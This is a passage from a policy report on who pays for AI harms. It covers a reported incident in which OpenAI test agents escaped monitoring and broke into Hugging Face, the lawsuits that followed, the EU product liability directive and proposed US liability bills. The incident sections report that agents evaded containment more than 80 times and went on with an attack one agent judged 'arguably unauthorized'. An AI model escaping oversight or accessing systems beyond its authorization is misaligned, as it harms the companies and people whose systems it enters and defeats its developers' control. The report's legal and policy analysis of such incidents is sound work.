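AI safeguards made it harder for Hugging Face to investigate the attack. It tried to use leading commercial models, from companies it did not name, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It had to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. OpenAI had removed such filters for the agents that carried out the attack. It later let Hugging Face join a programme that gives security teams access to its models for cyber defence.

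That help is the nearest thing to compensation that either company has announced. On 25 July Delangue said he had asked OpenAI's executives for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The $100 million was meant to protect against future attacks and was not an estimate of what Hugging Face had lost. OpenAI published many of the details a month later, but there is no public sign that it provided the computing resources.

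During the incident, the agents also used four accounts on four other services and entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. California's complaint describes a much wider problem. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and it has warned dozens of organisations that agents entered their systems, Stanciuc reported. In some cases the agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. An employee whose identity is stolen a year from now would struggle to prove that one of these incidents led to the theft.

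OpenAI's own costs are better documented. In early August, it gave a figure of 3 million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour of use of one of the chips that run AI models, so the total equals 10,000 chips running for twelve and a half days. With help from three infrastructure experts, Forlini estimated that this was most likely worth about $7 million. She notes that OpenAI may have used chips it already had and spent nothing extra, but it still lost the research it could have done on them.

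The delays probably cost more. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release and moved staff to security work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also delayed Astra, a model it has since released. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since OpenAI said it was also tightening its safeguards because of Astra's abilities.

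These losses give OpenAI a reason to be more careful, and they came within weeks, without any court involvement. But they did not benefit anyone else. A company can lose a lot of money over an accident while the victim still pays for the repairs.

### The states' response

On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could do so safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also told the company to preserve its records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They cited press reports of disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests and of staff who sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

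The letter was not a court order. A complete halt would have carried its own risk, because a developer that stops testing its models for hacking skills may release one without knowing what it can do. The demand is better read as a call for stronger containment during tests, which OpenAI says it is now building.

Alabama went further on 24 August and issued a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. The Alabama Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that it wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. California opened a formal investigation the same month and served its own subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Florida, which was already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT,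 asked a court on 28 September to block the company from developing models without independent oversight.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal category for conduct that interferes with the community's rights, such as polluting a river. The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The state wants a court order to stop the harm, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fines of $2,500 per violation.

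The fines would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, far less than it spent on its own investigation. If it counted a violation for each of a million people who read a misleading statement, OpenAI would owe $2.5 billion. Either way, the fines would go to public funds and not to Hugging Face.

The nuisance claim is uncertain because American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. California's courts upheld a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court overturned one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

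OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory faces. It has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models broke into real systems during testing. But a company usually cannot escape responsibility for carelessness by showing that its competitors were careless too. The reply is a better argument for binding every developer to the same rules, and members of Congress have since proposed several such rules. California's suit was still at an early stage in early December.

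### *LASST v. OpenAI*

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September in San Francisco. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST wants an injunction, a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, including through its agents. LASST is not seeking damages. It accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and points to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to strengthen their cyber defences. In LASST's view, OpenAI is asking everyone else to pay for protection against a danger its own testing creates.

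California's computer-crime statute lets the owner of a computer sue for losses, including the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, so Hugging Face could try to recover part of its repair bill. LASST could not use this statute because the agents did not enter its computers. It relied instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which does not give private plaintiffs damages.

The nonprofit also had to show an injury of its own. It says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public about the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI could answer that such a group briefs people about AI risks anyway.

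LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not, and attributed this to "structural reasons". Hugging Face depends on AI developers to share their models on its platform, so a lawsuit could be bad for business. It may also have valued OpenAI's cooperation more than damages, and Delangue publicly thanked OpenAI for its help. Hugging Face can afford the loss, and the wider public has no say in whether it sues.

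An injunction could still prevent future harm, which Whitmer says is the aim, but its value would depend on the wording. OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face, so an order against *knowingly* causing such access might not have prevented the break-in. An order to monitor every test of this kind, or to cut the test computers off from the internet completely, would be more useful, but a judge would have to supervise technical choices that change every few months.

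OpenAI called the incident serious but said that the lawsuit was "completely without merit". The case does not appear to have produced a ruling.

### Why laws about intent fit badly

Legislators wrote computer-crime laws with human hackers in mind. California's statute punishes someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is a crime only if the hacker does it knowingly.

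One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the group carried on. If an employee had written that, a prosecutor would have strong evidence that the employee knew the attack was unauthorized. But an AI agent cannot be a defendant, and no one has shown that any OpenAI employee knew about the break-in while it was happening.

LASST relies partly on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps with the question of who acted, but the computer-crime statute still includes the word "knowingly", so LASST has to prove that somebody at OpenAI had the required knowledge.

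The group therefore also alleges wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth about something one strongly suspects. The warnings in May and June partly support this, because OpenAI learned from them that agents were getting around its controls and reaching the internet. But the warnings did not show that the agents were about to attack another company, and the staff who let the test continue may have misjudged the alert, which looks more like carelessness than wilful blindness.

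As in the chatbot cases, a rule that bases liability on what a company knew also gives companies a reason to monitor less. Nothing suggests that OpenAI left the monitoring off for this reason, but another company's lawyers might notice that knowing less could reduce its liability.

Negligence fits the facts better because it depends on what a careful company would have foreseen. California argues that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). However, American courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness when the victim lost only money, and most of Hugging Face's losses were purely financial. Product liability also fits badly, since OpenAI never sold the prototype or put it on the market.

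Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that criminal laws requiring human intent were hard to apply to autonomous systems. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Such a rule would give developers a strong reason to contain tests that could hurt people, but it probably would not have helped Hugging Face, which suffered no physical damage and is not critical infrastructure in the way a power grid or a hospital is. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, proposed "if you break it, you pay for it" as a broader principle.

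### Credit for disclosure

OpenAI could have disclosed much less. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know which company's model was behind it. OpenAI came forward the day after it linked the attack to its own model, and a month later it published a detailed technical report that described its own mistakes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently and published their findings the same day as OpenAI's report. LASST then used both reports as evidence in its lawsuit. If candour mainly leads to lawsuits, the next company may disclose less.

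The incentive to hide an incident can be strong. Suppose a company would have to pay $50 million if it admitted that its agents had entered another firm's systems. If it kept quiet, it would have a 20% chance of being caught and paying the same amount, so its expected cost would be $10 million, or $40 million less. A legislature could remove this incentive by reducing what companies pay to less than $10 million if they come forward, or by raising it to more than $250 million if they are caught hiding an incident.

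The reduction would be unfair if most of the $50 million was compensation, because the victim would then receive less money when the company was honest. It would be better to reduce only the fines of companies that come forward and to punish concealment more heavily.

How much credit OpenAI deserves is debatable. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement and had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, so investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear trustworthy. Hutchins called its first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". In that statement, OpenAI mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models.

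OpenAI's dealings with investigators raise a more serious objection. California says that the company answered its subpoena mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted documents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling. If that is true, OpenAI was much less open in answering a public authority's questions than in publishing facts of its own choosing. A discount for candour should depend on how a company answers investigators as well as on what it publishes.

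## The European Union's strict liability for software

From 9 December 2026, companies that put defective software on the European market must pay for the injuries it causes, even if they took all reasonable care. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets these rules and replaces a 1985 product liability law. It addresses two problems that victims have met in American courts, where companies argue that their software is not a product and hold most of the evidence. But the directive covers only some kinds of loss.

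Two invented cases show how far strict liability reaches. Anna, who lives in Germany and takes a blood thinner, asks a health app's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. A Berlin start-up sells the app, which runs on an American developer's language model. The chatbot tells her ibuprofen is safe, so she takes it and suffers internal bleeding. The injury costs €40,000, including €15,000 that her health insurer spends on treatment. Leila, also in Germany, applies for a job that pays €60,000 a year. The employer's screening software, which is biased against people with foreign names, gives her a low score, and the employer turns her down.

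### Software as a product, and who counts as its maker

The directive treats software as a product however the customer gets it, whether it is a program on a phone, a chatbot on a remote server or an app that a company gives away. Both Anna's app and the software that scored Leila qualify. Under this definition, OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would be of little use in Europe. A bill in the US Senate would also define AI systems as products.

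Information, however, is not a product. The directive's preamble gives media files and e-books as examples. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper columnist mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

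The companies will probably argue that Anna, too, relied on bad information. The better view is that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper that only prints what somebody wrote, produces its answer by running, and the lawmakers had in mind damage that software causes "through its execution". Anna's claim depends on this point, which no court has decided under the new rules.

The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, sells it under their own name or builds it for their own use. The start-up is therefore the manufacturer of Anna's app. The American developer is liable as the maker of a component if its model made the app defective. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

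A company that only uses software it has bought, as Leila's employer does, is not a manufacturer, but it can become one by substantially modifying the product. For example, a deployer that removed a model's safeguards and so created a danger the developer had not foreseen would be liable for the modified version.

### What makes software defective

Anna has to prove that the app was defective, meaning less safe than the law requires or than the public has a right to expect, but she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts consider how the company presented the product, who it is for and how people can be expected to use it. That includes some misuse, such as by children or by a machine operator who loses concentration. A warning alone does not make a defective product safe, so the start-up cannot defeat Anna's claim just by pointing to a notice that its chatbot does not give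 medical advice.

Not every wrong answer is a defect, though. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000 questions about medicines. The public might accept that, as it accepts occasional mistakes by pharmacists, or it might expect a health app to check every answer against a list of well-known drug interactions. The directive sets no error rate, so a court may ask what a safer design would have done, as many American courts do. But the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

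A court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective. Everyone who uses a given version of a chatbot uses the same model, so once one victim has proved a defect, later victims might not have to repeat all the technical work. The company could reply that each conversation is different.

The directive also covers software that keeps learning after release. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. For injuries, this closes much of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because a company can owe compensation even when nobody is to blame. The executive delayed by the adaptive lift would still receive nothing, because he lost only money.

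### Hidden evidence and the burden of proof

Anna has a record of her conversation with the chatbot, but the companies have the test results and any complaints from other patients. To get these, she must first give the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the saved conversation and her medical records. The court must then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. It can make them compile new documents from information they already have and present technical material clearly. It can also protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing.

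American courts already order companies to hand over many documents, as UnitedHealth has had to do. In many European countries, victims have had much weaker rights to see a company's files, so the change is greater there.

If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A European court could apply this presumption to a company that wrongly denied having crash data, as Tesla did in *Benavides*. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the directive leaves unclear what counts as a failure to disclose. Late or incomplete answers are likely to cause disputes. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has, so a vendor that never recorded applicants' ages would have no age data to hand over.

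The table lists this presumption with the others that can help a victim. The company may rebut any of them.

| What the victim establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a bottle that explodes | A defect |
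| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | That the defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The presumption for excessively difficult cases matters most for AI. The lawmakers named machine learning as one source of difficulty. Anna would need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her bleeding, and would not have to explain how the model works. Patients on blood thinners sometimes bleed even when the software works properly, so the question of cause could decide her case.

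Suppose 100 patients each lost €40,000 after similar advice, and the advice caused the injury in 60 cases, but nobody can tell which. A court that applied the usual standard of near-certainty would award nothing, although the companies had caused €2.4 million of harm. If a 60% chance counts as likely, the companies would pay all 100 patients a total of €4 million. That is €1.6 million too much, but it is a smaller error than awarding nothing.

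### Which losses count

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Discrimination |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Invasion of privacy, including data leaks |
| Damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work | Damage to the defective product itself |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Loss of data that the owner also uses for work |
| Financial losses that follow from any of these, such as lost pay | Financial loss alone |

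Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The old law excluded property damage below €500, and BEUC's *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products* lists the removal of that threshold among the improvements for consumers.

Leila may be able to show that the software treated her unfairly, but her claim fails because the directive covers neither discrimination nor the loss of a salary she never had. If the rejection led to medically recognised depression, the directive would cover that damage. She would still have to persuade a court that biased software is unsafe as well as unfair, which would be difficult.

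She can still sue the employer under discrimination law. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it, but the useful facts are inside the software. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that EU law gives a rejected applicant no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a court may count the employer's silence against it. If she would not have got the job even without the discrimination, German law limits her compensation for the discrimination itself to three months' pay, which is €15,000 for this job.

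Many losses from AI agents fall outside the directive. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. Only people can claim, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive even if OpenAI had been selling the agents that broke in. The directive also does not cover harm to society as a whole, such as false news before an election, unless a particular person also suffers one of the listed kinds of damage.

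These limits also weaken the incentive to test. If a company expects to pay only for injuries, and injuries make up only a fifth of the likely losses, it will skip some tests that would save society more than they cost.

### When several companies are liable

Liability is joint and several, so Anna can collect her €25,000 from either the start-up or the developer, and her insurer can recover its €15,000 in the same way. If the start-up is bankrupt, the developer pays everything. Whichever company pays can usually claim a contribution from the other, but a small software firm may persuade the larger company that builds its program into a product to give up that right.

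A company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the victim. OpenAI, for example, could not exclude its liability through terms of service like those it cites against the Raine family. A court may still reduce an award if the victim was also at fault, so Anna might receive less if she had ignored her doctor's explicit warning about ibuprofen.

A third party's fault does not reduce the award. If a European court had found Tesla's car defective in *Benavides*, Tesla would have owed the full compensation even though the driver was also to blame. By the Florida jury's figures, that would have been $129 million instead of about $43 million. But European courts rarely award punitive damages, which made up most of Tesla's $243 million bill, and they usually award much less for suffering. Victims in Europe may therefore win more easily but receive less money.

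### Undiscoverable defects, updates and open-source software

A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. A start-up could not use this defence for a problem described in a research journal, even if it had never heard of the problem. A developer also could not call sycophancy undiscoverable, because researchers at Anthropic published evidence of it in 2023. If a failure were of a kind nobody could have discovered, the defence would apply and the victim would bear the loss.

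Member states can keep existing laws that deny companies this defence. They can also introduce new exceptions for particular types of product if the public interest justifies them. A state could therefore make developers of medical chatbots pay even for undiscoverable defects.

For most products, the maker can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence is much narrower for software, because the maker often keeps control of it. As long as a company can update its software, it is liable for defects caused by an update, by the software's continued learning or by the lack of an update needed for safety. If these rules had applied and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had injured someone, the company could not have avoided liability by showing that the original model was safe. A company is not liable for harm caused by an owner's failure to install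 a security fix that the company supplied.

Updates also affect which law applies. Products on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules, under which it was unclear whether software was a product. But an update that substantially changes a product and its risks makes it a new product under the directive. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after a product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, and a substantial change restarts that period.

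The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. If a company builds a volunteer's code into something it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that code. The exemption does not apply to software supplied for a price, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software. The exemption is harder to apply when a large company gives away a model's weights to win customers for its other services. Courts may well find that the directive applies because the company has a commercial reason to release the model.

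### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Its two main provisions, described in the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and the damage. The victim would still have had to prove the fault.

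This proposal would have helped Leila more than Anna. The Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) used recruitment software as an example. Leila could have asked a court for information about the system that scored her. If that information showed that the vendor had broken a relevant duty, such as checking its training data for bias, and that this had probably affected her score, the court could have presumed that the breach caused her loss. But if the vendor had met every duty, she would have received nothing.

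The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Euronews, 2025). US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Later events support the view that its prospects were poor. In May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee called the law premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew it in October, and in December Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

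The break-in at Hugging Face has revived the debate. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to bring the law back. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that national governments had shown "a big reluctance" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law that also covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

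Reviving the old text would not achieve that much, since it kept the requirement to prove fault. A July 2025 study for Parliament found that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI, and it recommended strict liability for such systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. Strict liability would help Leila only if it also covered discrimination.

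### Arguments from industry and consumer groups

BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues that people cannot check whether a product is safe before they buy it, so they should not have to bear the cost alone when it injures them. The argument is stronger for a chatbot, because its developer can change it overnight. Soares reports that Van Sparrentak wants the law to make AI companies pay for the damage their products cause, as the maker of an exploding phone charger has to.

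Businesses object mainly to the rules on evidence. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, told the Bundestag that the burden-of-proof rules in Germany's bill would create disproportionate bureaucracy and were broader than the directive required. The complaint is most persuasive when applied to small firms. If it costs €50,000 to find and explain the evidence in a €20,000 claim, a firm may settle even when its product was safe. Courts can reduce this problem by keeping disclosure orders proportionate, but a small firm cannot know in advance whether they will.

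In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) considers the directive more important than the AI Act for small Austrian firms that build software. Januschewsky is about to test an app with outside users and will soon be in that position.

The end of the AI Liability Directive may make the patchwork of AI regulation worse. Without a common law, fault claims over AI remain subject to 27 sets of national rules, and a company that sells across Europe has to know all of them. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that some companies welcomed the directive's end because they hoped it would "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation".

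Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replies that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act mainly aims to prevent harm and does not create a general right to compensation.

### Why an AI Act fine does not pay the victim

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies that break its rules. For the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one in Anna's app, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, or 15,000 times Anna's losses. The money would go into public budgets, and Anna would receive none of it. Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who negotiated the Act, also criticizes its fines for not going to the people harmed.

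A fine can still deter a company when no victim could sue. The two systems are also linked, because a company that broke a mandatory safety rule may face a presumption that its product was defective. An investigation by the authorities could therefore give Anna evidence she could not afford to gather herself.

Much of the Act does not yet apply. Bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025 and duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). About three weeks later, the Commission began asking developers about their safety practices.

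Companies have more time to comply with the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Parliament approved a simplification of the Act in June 2026, and governments gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The simplification postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. Until the rules apply, victims cannot use a breach of them to establish a defect, and Leila's employer can buy screening software that does not have to meet them.

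### National laws

A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law will cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December.

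Austria is late in writing the directive into its own law. Its public consultation ended on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament, Januschewsky writes. An Austrian with Anna's injury could not rely directly on the directive against the start-up, because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Austrian judges would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed. If that was not enough, she could try to sue Austria for the loss caused by its delay. If she won, taxpayers would pay for an injury caused by the start-up's app.

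## American proposals to move the cost to developers or to limit it

The United States has no national equivalent of the European directive. Americans harmed by an AI system rely mainly on state negligence and product liability law, most of which judges developed long before chatbots existed. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress and state legislators proposed some bills that would let more victims sue developers or reduce what victims have to prove. They proposed others that would protect developers from lawsuits or override state AI laws.

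The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that holding developers liable under it would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Some of the lawyers suing AI companies also think current consumer protection and product liability law can address much of the problem. But courts have decided very few cases about AI agents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell those models to do.

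None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

AB 316, the California law that LASST cites against OpenAI, is already in force. It stops any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Without the law, a developer could argue that the system's own decision broke the link between the company's conduct and the damage, as a stranger's crime sometimes does.

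AB 316 rules out Matthias's responsibility gap as an excuse, though a judge might have rejected it anyway. The law does not by itself make anyone pay. The victim still has to prove that carelessness or a defect caused the loss, and the company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault.

### Four ways to sue under the AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would change a victim's claim much more. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in autumn 2025. Hawley asked why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but should not be able to sue the maker of an AI product, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The bill would define AI systems as products, which would end the argument over whether ChatGPT is a service. It would also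 let victims sue developers in federal court on any of four grounds.

| Ground | What the victim must prove, besides causation |
|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer did not take reasonable care and, in most cases, a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk |
| Inadequate warning | The developer carelessly failed to warn of a risk that it knew about or should have foreseen |
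| Broken promise | The product did not match a specific statement the developer had made about it |
| Dangerous defect | The product was unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed, in foreseeable use or misuse |

Only the last ground is strict liability, which would apply even if the developer had taken "all possible care". Because it includes foreseeable misuse, OpenAI could not defeat a claim like the Raine family's just by showing that a teenager had broken its terms of use. A developer would not have to warn of an obvious danger, but the court would presume that a danger was not obvious to anyone under 18.

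The bill covers more kinds of loss than the European directive, including financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. Leila, the job applicant in the previous section's example, could claim her lost salary if she proved that a defect in the screening software caused her rejection.

The bill's strict liability ground may be weaker than it looks, because proving that a model was badly designed could require much the same evidence as proving negligence. The bill sets a test for defective design only in negligence claims, so judges would probably borrow one for strict liability from state law. In many states, the test is whether a reasonable alternative design existed.

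### Inferring a defect from what happened

A victim may be able to win a careless-design claim without identifying what was wrong with the software. The bill lets a court infer a defect if the accident is the kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes do not fully explain it. If a user asks an agent to rename some files and it deletes a whole archive, a jury could conclude that the agent was defective without examining the model's parameters.

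This inference would help less in the suicide cases, because suicide usually has several causes and also happens without any AI product. But the victim would only have to show that other influences do not account for the whole harm, not rule out every one of them. Courts in many states already allow similar inferences about ordinary products. The European rule is stronger because, in the situations it lists, the judge must presume a defect unless the company disproves it, while a jury under the American bill could hear the same facts and decline to draw the inference.

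A product that breaks a safety law would automatically count as defective with respect to the risk that the law addresses. A developer that obeyed the law would have a stronger case but could still lose.

### When the deployer pays for the developer's mistake

A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it, but not just for using the system as its developer intended. It could also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the reach of American courts.

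Suppose a defective chatbot at a clinic causes a patient $500,000 of harm, and the start-up that built it is bankrupt. The clinic would owe the $500,000 and could seek reimbursement from the start-up, but would probably get little or nothing. If the start-up were solvent and a party to the case, the court would have to release the clinic on request, unless the clinic had done something wrong itself.

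The rule protects patients when a developer cannot pay damages, and it gives clinics a reason to check whether their suppliers carry insurance. But a small clinic cannot easily judge a supplier's finances, so it may prefer to buy from a large company, which would make it harder for start-ups to compete.

Careless deployers would face less liability under the bill. A hospital that used a cost forecast to ration care would probably escape liability if the developer had marketed the forecast for that purpose. Otherwise, the hospital would be liable only if it intentionally misused the forecast. Other laws might apply, but the bill gives deployers little reason to check whether a product suits their patients or applicants.

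The rule for shared fault is also unclear. The bill makes a developer and deployer who both contributed to a harm "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion that each caused. If the developer caused 80% of a patient's $500,000 loss and the clinic, as deployer, caused 20%, the usual meaning of joint and several liability would let the patient collect the full amount from the clinic. If courts read "portion" literally, the patient could collect only $100,000 from the clinic.

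### Contract terms and the limits of the bill

Developers could not use their contracts with deployers to waive rights, exclude a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. The same ban would apply to the terms of use that ordinary users accept. It would probably cover clauses that force users into private arbitration or stop them from joining a class action, but the word "unreasonably" leaves room for some caps on damages. In the earlier example of a biased hiring tool, a judge would have to decide whether a $500,000 cap was reasonable when applicants could lose $5 million.

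The bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even over harm that happened before then. A family whose child died in 2025 could therefore use it, subject to a four-year time limit. Covering past harm could compensate victims but could not make past products safer, and companies would probably challenge it as unfair.

It would also have done little for Hugging Face. The definitions include companies among those who can suffer harm, but the clause on who may sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. The rules on defective products also apply at the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed its prototype. The drafters were thinking mainly of chatbots and their users. Durbin is retiring from the Senate in January, so the next version will need a new Democratic sponsor.

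### Bills about agents that harm strangers

After the break-in at Hugging Face, lawmakers turned their attention to people and companies harmed by AI systems they had never used. On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers only to an announcement.

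*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a report from Taiwan, gives the bill's main terms. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. An operator would face civil and criminal liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Attorneys general could prosecute both, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

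This would address the problem of intent that makes the Hugging Face case difficult. A prosecutor would only have to show that OpenAI should have known what its agents could do, even if nobody there knew about the break-in. After the summer of 2026, any leading developer would find it hard to deny that it should have known, so most cases would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

A "should have known" standard is close to ordinary negligence, which is a low threshold for sending someone to prison. Hawley described a higher threshold when he said the bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The staff who let OpenAI's test continue after an alert may have been careless without knowingly ignoring a risk, which could make them negligent but not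 reckless. A sensible compromise would be to require recklessness for criminal punishment and only negligence for damages.

The existing hacking law lets a person or company that has lost at least $5,000 sue the hacker. If the bill treated a careless developer as a hacker for this purpose, Hugging Face could sue in its own name.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House of Representatives, published a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. On the same day, the leading Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee presented a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

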